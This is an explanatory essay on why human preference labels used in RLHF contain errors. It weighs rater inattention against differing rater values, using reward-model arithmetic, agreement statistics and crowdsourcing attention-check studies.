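# Inattention or Rater Values: What Causes Errors in Human Preference Labels

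## How preference labels are made, and what counts as an error in them

Companies build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and much of this stage relies on human judgement. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same request and records which one is better. This record is called a preference label. Raters may be gig workers, specialists on contract or users of the product. Training a model on preference labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

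Many preference labels are inconsistent, disputed or wrong, and there are two common explanations. One is inattention, where raters who are tired, hurried or poorly paid answer without forming a judgement. The other is that raters do pay attention but want different things, whether in politics, morals or matters of taste such as how long an answer should be. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the labels to guide a model's behaviour, because collecting more labels from the same raters averages out random mistakes but not a bias that most of them share.

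Which explanation fits better depends partly on what "wrong" means, and a label can be wrong in more than one sense.

### From a click to a reward

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had raters in its early research converse with a model, compare two candidate replies and mark a preference on an eight-point scale from strongly for A to strongly for B. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater with no preference must still lean one way. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other designs. Some interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle. Others ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each response separately, and the developer then pairs a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training, so most of this detail never reaches the model.

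The winner need not be a good answer. It only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be false.

Developers often work with raters through a vendor, and the two companies agree in advance on a long document of instructions. A smaller contract, around $500,000 by Lambert's account, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

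The labels then train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

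Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability. In the example, a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. One careless label for B therefore cancels almost three correct labels for A. The adjustments balance when 73% of the labels are for A.

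So the model learns a gap of 1 from any 73–27 split, whatever caused it. Every rater might find the pair close and waver, 27% of raters might firmly and permanently prefer B, or everyone who reads the pair might prefer A while 54% of the labels are random and half of those go to B. The scores are the same in all three cases, and the language model is then trained to get high scores. Datasets often don't even record the split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, notes that the major public preference datasets hold one rater's label per item or a single consensus.

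### What people still label in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human labels alone. In mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically, against a known solution or by running tests, and reward the model for passing (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For open-ended requests, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model checks one by one and combines into a score. Training then depends heavily on the quality of the judging model, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. A language model can also replace the rater and choose between the two responses. According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI preference costs less than a cent.

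People still judge model outputs in domains where no automatic check is adequate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in these domains. According to Lambert, model-written text has largely replaced human-written example answers. But the leading labs, he says, still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need human labels to anchor them.

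AI companies still use human raters for programming, even though it is the leading example of automatic checking. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) described a project in which about 1,000 software engineers compared code from two models to improve Anthropic's programming tool, at $280 for a task of about an hour. Tests can show that code runs, but whether a professional would have written it that way is a matter of judgement. Companies also buy comparisons for evaluation. Lambert reports that Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to companies.

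*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most developers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. There is no public information on how much any current model depends on these labels. Research on rater error has to rely on the datasets that academics and a few companies have released. An engineer paid $280 a task may well make errors for different reasons than a crowdworker paid cents per item.

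Lambert also repeats, as folklore, a rule of thumb from early debates about replacing raters with models, which holds that human preference data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI preference data is low-noise, high-bias. The rule points towards inattention as the cause of errors in human labels, since we would expect random carelessness to produce noise without bias. His textbook, however, warns of biases in human labels that pass directly to the trained model.

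### Agreement and kappa

Researchers usually check labels by having two raters judge the same items, for example 100 pairs, and counting how often their judgments match.

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 pairs, so percent agreement is 75%. Some of that would happen by luck. Rater 1 picks A 75% of the time and Rater 2 does so 70% of the time, so two people clicking blindly at those rates would both land on A in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and both on B in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, for a total of 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

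kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both raters had picked A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha for those in which they do not. Researchers have not agreed on which measure is best or what value counts as good. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of 22 published measures, many mathematically equivalent.

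None of these numbers measures whether a label is correct. Two raters who always click the left-hand response agree on every item. Careful people can also agree on something useless. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA team that worked hard to get its coders to agree on how violent television programmes were. The team succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

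Nor does disagreement show that anyone made a mistake. Lambert opens his lecture with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in regular rhyme and one looser, and asks which is better. Two attentive readers can split on that for good. (By one estimate that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites, fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets come from pure error.)

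### Three standards a label can fail

A label can only be called an error relative to some standard. At least three standards are possible: what the rater would say after careful thought, what the population the model serves would say, and a fact or written rule.

Suppose a user asks whether their state should require voters to show photo identification. Response A sets out the main arguments on both sides at equal length. Response B mostly argues for the requirement, as a safeguard against fraud, and gives the objections one sentence. A conservative rater reads both carefully, picks B, and would pick B again next month. The label is correct by the standard of the rater's own considered judgement, but it is an error if the developer has a written rule that the model must treat political views even-handedly. If the standard is the population's preference, and 60% of the country's adults would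 pick A, the label is wrong as a verdict on the pair. It is still what the developer needs as one vote in a sample, because 40% of a representative sample should pick B.

If B were instead a response that mostly argues against the requirement, on the grounds that it keeps poor and elderly citizens from voting, and a progressive rater chose it, every verdict would stay the same. A rater who clicks A without reading anything produces a label that satisfies the rule but carries no information about what the rater thinks.

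Developers use written rules of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override. To test even-handedness, Anthropic (2026) asks a model for the same kind of help twice, once from each side of a political issue, and has another Claude model grade whether the two answers match in depth and quality. The test covers 150 topics and has 1,350 such pairs. But such a rule is itself a choice about values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer". A rater who sincerely breaks the rule has departed from the developer's choice, which is different from making an arithmetic error.

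OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a rough measure of how often public preferences differ from a written rule. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and a model ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate agreement because the ranking model was trained on human preference data, but these are the topics where one would expect disagreement if differences in values caused it.

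Changing the standard can also change which labels count as errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset in which four people judged, for 500 items, whether one sentence follows from another, and gave their reasons. Two months later the same four reviewed the pooled answers and reasons without knowing whose they were. In the simplest version of the analysis, a typical label had roughly an 18% chance of departing from the consensus, but only about a 7% chance of being rejected later by the person who gave it. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of people rejecting their own labels were about a third lower, because they were defending their minority readings. The task isn't a preference task, four people is very few, and the paper derives its measure of ambiguity from the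 labels themselves, which probably inflates the ninefold figure. Still, the effect of ambiguity changed direction when only the standard changed.

### Where bad labels come from

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and sorted the causes of labelling problems into five groups. The examples in the table illustrate these causes when a rater compares two responses.

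| Source | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater picks the response with neater headings and reads neither |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | The task is to pick the "more helpful" response; one is kinder, the other more complete |
| Impossibility | The item holds too little information | Both responses summarise a document that the rater cannot see |
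| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or opinions | The two responses on voter identification |
| Identity | The label comes from outside the intended group | A rater pastes the pair into a chatbot and submits its choice |

A rater's politics and background belong under subjectivity, not "identity." Error includes inattention, but a diligent rater can also make errors by misreading the instructions. Neither inattention nor rater values explains ambiguity and impossibility, which are easy to mistake for carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as proof of error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when a bad task was the more likely cause of such widespread disagreement.

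They suggest reducing subjectivity by improving the instructions. That suits a developer with a rule to enforce, but a developer who wants to know what the public prefers could repeat the mistake of the television study, where tight definitions produced agreement but lost the viewers' own opinions.

The interviewees mostly thought of errors as honest slips, from fatigue or from shortcuts such as scanning for keywords, and less as cheating. They were researchers describing their own projects, so they may have seen less cheating than people who run a crowdsourcing platform do. Survey research calls such shortcuts satisficing. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, argued that when the best answer to a question would take mental effort, some people settle for a satisfactory one. They may consider the question incompletely or in a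 biased way, which is the milder form, or not consider it at all. Typical signs include taking the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, and giving every item in a list the same rating. Satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* applies this claim to the tendency to choose whichever option comes last.

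Comparing two long technical answers for a small fee seems to meet all of those conditions. A mild satisficer might read both opening paragraphs and choose the answer with the better one, while a strong satisficer might just click the answer on the left. Neither habit produces purely random error. If longer answers tend to open more impressively, a rater who reads only the openings will repeatedly favour longer answers, and from the labels alone this would look like a preference for length.

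### The two explanations in testable form

One way to test the inattention hypothesis is to choose a standard, collect the labels that fail it, and have the same raters judge those pairs again with ample time, good pay and a reason to care. If inattention is the main cause of the errors, most of the new labels will meet the standard.

If the values hypothesis is right, most of these labels will stay the same. They will change when people with different values take over the task, in a direction that one could predict from those values. The direction matters because stability alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A rater who is always careless is also stable, as is one who misunderstood the instructions on the first day.

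Some labels will fit neither prediction. If every rater gets a pair wrong, however hard they try, the cause is probably the instructions, the item or a bias that nearly everyone shares. If a rater's answer keeps changing regardless of effort, the rater may have no opinion to record, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it, and that both assumptions are weakest on value-laden questions. They add that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. Their disagreement looks like a clash of values, but a clearer instruction might remove it.

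The standard used to judge labels limits how much error either hypothesis can explain. If the standard is the rater's own considered judgement, the values hypothesis fails by definition, because a label that expresses a settled value is correct. If the standard is the population's views, sincere values cause error only to the extent that the pool of raters differs from the population. Values can explain the most error when the standard is a written rule, because any sincere departure from the rule counts as a mistake.

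Rater values are often called "ideology" in this debate, but the word has two senses. The narrow sense covers political and moral views, which can hardly affect a choice between two poems about goldfish or two ways of sorting a list. The wide sense includes any stable preference, and a preference for short answers, formal prose or plenty of caveats could decide almost any comparison. A study that finds no link between raters' political party and their labels is therefore evidence against the influence of ideology only in the narrow sense.

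## Statistical models: what each kind of error would look like in the data

Carelessness and differing values can both produce the 73–27 split described earlier, but they predict different results when a company buys more labels and when a rater sees the same pair twice. A small probability model of each explanation makes these predictions exact.

### Inattention as a coin flip

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin. On each pair, the rater judges properly with probability θ (theta) and otherwise picks at random. If p is the probability that an attentive rater prefers A, then

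P(label is A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

If 80% of attentive raters prefer response A, and raters pay attention 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, A gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the labels on average. The random choices move the expected split towards 50–50 but don't change which response is ahead.

A company can make up for this kind of carelessness by buying two or three times as many labels. If five of these careless raters vote on the pair, the majority picks A about 85% of the time, compared with 94% for five attentive raters. With thirteen careless raters, the majority picks A 95% of the time.

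Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a second version alongside the coin flip. Here low effort shrinks the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(rA − rB)))

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and with θ = 0 it is a coin flip. Values in between describe a rater who skims every pair, while the coin-flip model describes one who reads some pairs and ignores others. The two models differ most on easy pairs. If 99% of attentive raters would pick A, a rater with θ = 0.7 picks B about 16% of the time under the coin-flip model but only 4% of the time under the scaled one. By the same paper's criteria, golden questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items, so they would expose a rater who ignores some pairs much sooner than one who skims them all.

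*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the scaled model as restrictive because it gives each rater one number, θ, for all contexts, although a person may be reliable on some kinds of request and not on others. The predicted labels also depend only on the product θ(rA − rB), so halving every rater's θ and doubling every score gap leaves them unchanged. Under this model, the labels can therefore show that one rater is more careful than another, but not how careful the whole pool is.

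### Value differences as groups

Now suppose every rater pays attention, but the raters fall into two groups. Raters in the first group, 60% of the pool, choose A with probability 0.9, and those in the second choose it with probability 0.2. A then gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the labels. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that 62% more precise.

If the model's users split 30–70 between the same two groups, A would get 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of their votes, and B should win. The company's pool gives the wrong winner, and larger panels make that result look more certain. A majority of five raters from the pool picks A 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it more than 99% of the time. To fix this, the company has to recruit different raters or give some of them more weight. Either way, it needs to know who belongs to which group.

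Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, separate the two kinds of disagreement in a similar way. They define label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's own judgement. They distinguish this from disagreement between liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of a political text by consistent but different standards. They prove that when labels are opinions, scoring a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) against a panel's majority vote can bias the result. For such labels, they recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

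Groups also differ in how strongly they feel. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that when anonymous raters differ, choices alone cannot identify the average preference. Suppose the 60% group still chooses A with probability 0.9, but the other group now chooses it with probability 0.01. A gets 54% of the labels. In Bradley-Terry scores, though, the first group puts A ahead by 2.2 and the second puts B ahead by 4.6, so the average favours B by about 0.5. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would rank A first. (The calculation treats a consistent choice as a strong preference, which is only right if both groups are equally careful.)

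### Comparing raters with themselves

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous labels, however many there are, can reliably identify the cause of a 50–50 split. The split might come from raters who waver, from a permanent division between raters, or from people with no preference whom the interface forces to choose. To distinguish these causes, researchers need another kind of data, and the most useful kind comes from showing raters the same pair again.

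Consider a rater who has a fixed preference on each pair and pays attention with probability θ at each showing. With probability θ² the rater is attentive both times and gives the same label twice. Otherwise at least one label is a coin flip, and the two match half the time. So

self-agreement = θ² + (1 − θ²)/2 = (1 + θ²)/2

A rater who repeats the same label on 68% of pairs has θ² = 0.36, and so θ = 0.6.

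Next, take two raters with the same θ who share a preference on a pair with probability s. If both are attentive, they agree with probability s. If not, they agree half the time:

between-rater agreement = θ²s + (1 − θ²)/2 = 1/2 + θ²(2s − 1)/2

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the main test:

self-agreement − between-rater agreement = θ²(1 − s)

If all raters want the same thing, s is 1 and the gap is zero, however careless they are. A positive gap means that some of the disagreement between raters persists when they see the same item again.

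The table uses invented numbers. In each row, two raters agree on 66% of pairs, which could result from carelessness, differences in values, or both.

| Raters | θ | s | Self-agreement | Between-rater agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, same values | 0.57 | 1 | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| Careful, different values | 1 | 0.66 | 100% | 66% | 34 points |
| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.75 | 82% | 66% | 16 points |

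In the last row, raters disagree with each other on 34% of pairs and with themselves on 18%. With perfect attention, they would still disagree with each other on 25% of pairs, because s is 0.75. Subtracting 18% from 34% gives 16%, which is too low because coin flips also make some raters with opposite preferences agree by accident.

Saravanan and colleagues prove a more general version that does not depend on coin flips. A label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1, and each rater has an average score for a pair over many imagined showings. The gap equals half the variance of those averages across raters, provided that each rater's tendency stays the same between showings and nothing else, such as memory of the first answer, links the two labels.

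Testing a whole dataset takes relatively few labels. With 400 repeated pairs and another 400 that two raters label, a gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 100 of each, the margin is about 12. Diagnosing a single pair takes many more labels. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, the method worked reliably with at most 64 repeats per pair, alongside 512 ordinary labels and some that let raters abstain. Their mathematical guarantee for the same case would require about 9,000 repeats.

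### Where the test fails

The step from 68% self-agreement to θ = 0.6 assumes that a rater's attention can change between showings of the same pair, which suits passing lapses. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that attention depends on the pair, so a rater who skips a pair the first time also skips it the second time. This suits a rater who gives up on every long answer. If attentive raters never contradict themselves, self-agreement under this second assumption is (1 + θ)/2, and 68% means θ = 0.36, so the rater judged 36% of the pairs properly rather than 60%.

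Near-ties could explain many, perhaps all, of the cases where a rater gives the same pair a different label the second time. An attentive rater who finds a pair close might choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The chance of giving the same label twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, even with no carelessness. If every rater has the same 80/20 preference, two different raters also agree 68% of the time. The gap between within-rater and between-rater agreement, which estimates stable differences between raters, is then correctly zero. Near-ties therefore distort the estimate of attention more than the estimate of stable differences.

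Checking labels against an expert's doesn't easily separate careless raters from careful ones. When opinion on a pair is evenly split, the coin-flip formula gives 50% whatever θ is, so both kinds of rater look alike. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined four preference datasets and found that in three of them opinion on most pairs was not clear-cut. They estimated that even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to tell a fully committed rater from a substandard one.

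Unequal attention creates a gap between self-agreement and between-rater agreement even when raters have the same values. In a pool where everyone prefers A, suppose half the raters always pay attention and the other half always choose at random. The attentive raters always repeat their labels and the others do so half the time, so average self-agreement is 75%. Two randomly chosen raters are both attentive a quarter of the time and always agree when they are. All other pairs agree half the time, so between-rater agreement is 62.5%. The 12.5-point gap arises entirely because some raters are consistently more careless than others.

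Habitual satisficing has the same effect. Suppose half the raters in a pool always pick the longer response, while the other half read carefully and prefer the longer one on half of the pairs. Every rater's self-agreement is 100% and between-rater agreement is 75%, the same as if all the raters were attentive but had different values on a quarter of comparisons. Swapping the two responses at the second showing exposes a rater who always clicks on the left, because they then contradict themselves every time, but a rater who always picks the longer response will still choose the same one.

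Chew and colleagues studied four people judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some of them endorsed each other's answers more consistently than general strictness or the difficulty of the items could explain. A shared way of reading the sentences would produce this pattern, but Chew and colleagues note that training on the same examples would too, as would a shared shortcut such as relying on how many words the two sentences have in common.

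It is also doubtful that careless labels split evenly between the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leans in particular directions. Such a bias can change which response wins. Suppose 55% of attentive raters prefer A, but 30% of labels are careless and four in five of those go to B because its headings are neater. A's share then falls to 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 44.5%. Collecting more labels from the same pool would make the wrong result look more certain, as it does when the pool has the wrong mix of values.

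Repeated choices alone cannot identify two other causes of error. A rater who has no preference but must choose anyway may answer in the same pattern as a careless one. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering an option to abstain can measure how common such raters are, provided they use it. A shared bias, such as a preference for confident false answers over hesitant true ones, leaves both rates of agreement high, so detecting it requires an outside standard such as a fact-check.

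### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the errors of judges, doctors and managers into similar parts. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, explain the terms with magistrates who decide on bail. Level noise is the difference in how often magistrates grant bail on average. Pattern noise depends on the case, as when a generally harsh magistrate is lenient towards white-collar defendants. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances, such as the weather.

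*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiotherapy, gives the arithmetic:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise consists of occasion noise, which is temporary, and stable pattern noise. For preference labels, inattention is mostly occasion noise, while rater values and some habits are stable pattern noise. Errors that raters share count as bias. Level noise largely drops out of a comparison, because a rater who is harsh on everything is equally harsh on both responses, though a habit of picking the left-hand response can remain. In the last row of the table of invented numbers, with labels again scored +1 and −1, the variance of the labels on a pair averages 0.68, of which 0.32 is stable and 0.36 is occasion noise.

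Stable pattern noise becomes bias when the raters differ from the model's users, as in the pool that chose A 62% of the time when users would have chosen it 41% of the time.

Kejriwal and colleagues found substantial noise in the labels for two sets of common-sense questions, one labelled in a laboratory and the other on a crowdsourcing platform. The noise shifted estimates of human accuracy by almost 10% in some cases and estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy by more than 4%. Each person labelled a question at most once, so the researchers could not separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and that the rest is noise of these kinds.

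### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Each of these models rests on an assumption about which part of a rater's behaviour is preference and which part is error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour cannot show whether that assumption is correct. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the behaviour.

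A rater who always picks the longer response may want long answers and choose correctly, want accurate answers and use length as a shortcut, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and click by reflex. All four explanations predict the same label on every pair, so more labels of the same kind would not show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account favours the wrong candidates. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The reflex account is among the simplest. The account in which the rater wants short answers and always fails is about as simple as the one in which the rater wants long answers and succeeds, because it only reverses two signs. Similarly, in the scaled Bradley-Terry formula, a negative θ with reversed scores gives the same probabilities.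 Their argument that the true account is more complicated than the absurd ones is partly informal, and they present it as a conjecture.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and how they go wrong. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, which is why the perverse rater seems ridiculous. But common sense is less help in deciding whether a rater values long answers or is satisficing by using length as a shortcut.

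Experiments also require assumptions, because a rater who changes a label when pay depends on quality may have started reading or started guessing what the payer wants. The table lists the assumption that each research design adds and one way it could fail.

| Design | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks and golden questions | Raters who fail obvious items are careless on ordinary ones | Raters recognise the checks and take care only there |
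| Showing the same pair twice | Values last between showings and carelessness does not | Habits last too, and raters may remember their answers |
| Sorting disagreements by cause | A reader can tell a slip from a difference of opinion | The reader counts unfamiliar opinions as slips |
| Comparing raters by politics or background | Differences between the groups come from values | The groups also differ in care or expertise |
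| Paying for better work | Labels that improve with pay were careless before | Raters learn to match the payer's taste |
| Paying partisans to be accurate | With money at stake, people report what they believe | People report what they expect the researcher to mark as right |
| Changing the time limit | More time brings labels closer to considered judgement | Raters don't use the extra time |
| Hard tasks with known answers | The answer key is correct | The key contains errors or contested judgements |
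| Training on planted errors | Researchers know the cause because they added the errors | Real errors follow a different pattern |

Response times are another possible source of evidence. Echenique and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which a person comparing two options accumulates evidence and answers when it reaches a threshold. A strong preference reaches the threshold sooner, so a quick answer indicates a strong preference. Choices and response times together can then recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater labels only one pair. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between rewards received at different times, though standard preference datasets don't record response times. It also depends on the assumption that all raters share the same threshold. A rater in a hurry has a lower threshold and answers quickly and almost at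 random, and the method would count these careless answers as strong preferences.

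## Attention research on crowdsourcing platforms

Most of what researchers know about careless online workers comes from surveys. Psychologists and political scientists recruit respondents on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do small tasks for small fees, and have tried many ways to find out which respondents read the questions. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005, was the first such site that researchers used widely. Two newer companies, Prolific and CloudResearch, screen their workers more closely. How much carelessness a study finds depends heavily on the platform and the test.

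### How to catch a respondent who isn't reading

Researchers rely on four main tests of attention. An instructed question tells the respondent which answer to pick, as in "Choose strongly disagree for this item". A contradictory pair is two opposite statements in the same questionnaire, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", and anyone who agrees with both probably hasn't read either. A response-time cutoff flags people who finish faster than they could have read the questions. Golden questions have near-certain answers, so they suit labelling work better than opinion surveys, where most questions have no right answer.

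Completion time is a weaker sign of attention than it seems, because someone who leaves the page open while doing something else looks slow and careful. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 500 people on each of four paid platforms and to a group of students. The median respondent took 619 seconds on MTurk and 625 on Prolific. Everyone watched one of three short videos during the survey and later had to pick out its description. On Prolific 83% chose correctly, compared with 52% on MTurk. Blind guessing would give 33%, so if everyone who had forgotten the video guessed, about 75% of the Prolific group and 28% of the MTurk group remembered it.

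### Opposite statements that go together

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave 27 pairs of contradictory statements to people on Prolific, MTurk and Connect, which uses CloudResearch's own pool of workers. All took the survey in 2024 and were paid $1.15. People who agree with "I sleep soundly" should tend to disagree with "I find it hard to get a good night's rest", so the correlation between the two answers should be negative. It was −0.83 on Connect and −0.66 on Prolific, but +0.49 on MTurk.

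The table counts the pairs whose correlation was statistically significant in each direction.

| Sample | People | Negative (as expected) | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 of 27 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| MTurk, open to all | 400 | 0 | 26 of 27 |
| The same, after screening | 211 | 0 | 18 of 27 |
| MTurk, experienced workers | 600 | 0 | 26 of 27 |
| The same, after screening | 232 | 1 | 7 of 27 |

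The experienced workers, who had each completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, did no better than the open sample. Kay then screened both MTurk samples, removing anyone who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed questions. This excluded 47% of the open sample and 61% of the experienced one, yet many opposite items still correlated positively. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the smaller samples, in which a correlation has to be larger to be significant.

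Random clicking would pull the correlations towards zero but not past it, so it would not produce this result. Kay attributes the result to careless people repeating themselves. Some give one answer all the way down the page, and others alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree" to avoid being caught. Either habit produces similar answers to opposite statements.

The coin-flip model of inattention is therefore wrong for many of these respondents. Their closest equivalent in preference labelling is a rater who always clicks on the left-hand response. A company can turn that habit into random error by shuffling which response appears on the left.

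### Checks that workers have learned to pass

Screening probably did so little because MTurk workers recognise the usual checks. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave about 1,300 workers five checks of increasing difficulty. Nearly everyone could do sums such as 17 − 12, which stand out among opinion questions. Among workers without special status, only about 40% also agreed that a runner who had finished a marathon in extreme heat was likely to be tired and that a student who had failed an important exam was likely to be upset. Fewer than 20% passed all five checks, including a final question about whether a person newly diagnosed with cancer was likely to feel glad.

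The scoring was strict, because any answer short of the strongest possible disagreement with the cancer statement counted as a failure. But a second measure of care gave a similar result. Each ordinary item appeared twice, the second time reworded, and Shimoni and Axelrod correlated each person's two sets of answers. Among workers hired without restrictions, the average correlation in the main experiment was 0.11. Removing everyone who failed the sums or the two easier common-sense checks raised it only to 0.16. Workers with Amazon's "Master" status, which the company awards for past performance, averaged about 0.7, and at least 90% of them passed every check.

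In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025) found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar tests. In February 2024 they gave 1,635 people on four platforms three common attention checks and a less familiar test called an infrequency scale, which has 11 statements that nearly all attentive people answer the same way. On MTurk, 77% of respondents passed at least two of the three common checks but failed the scale. Overall, 95% of MTurk respondents failed the scale, compared with 3% on Prolific. The average MTurk score was 20.8 out of 44, close to the average of 22 expected from random answers.

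Approval ratings offer little protection either. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic researchers usually pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of the answers, so careless workers can keep high approval ratings. Shimoni and Axelrod found almost no difference between workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and workers hired with no approval requirement. If a labelling vendor pays for every completed label, its own ratings would be just as uninformative.

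### Equal pay, unequal care

Attention already differed between platforms before ChatGPT was released. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with nearly 4,000 people in total. In the first study, from September 2020, 69% of Prolific respondents passed both attention checks, compared with about 46% on MTurk and 22% on each of two commercial survey panels, Qualtrics and Dynata. In the second, from March 2021, the researchers turned on each platform's quality filters. CloudResearch's respondents then did better on the attention checks than Prolific's, even though CloudResearch had recruited them from MTurk.

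Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) disputed the conclusions of an early version of the paper, which had compared the platforms with many of CloudResearch's filters turned off. Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, still ranked the platforms similarly, classing 68% of respondents as high-quality on Prolific, 62% on CloudResearch and 26% on MTurk.

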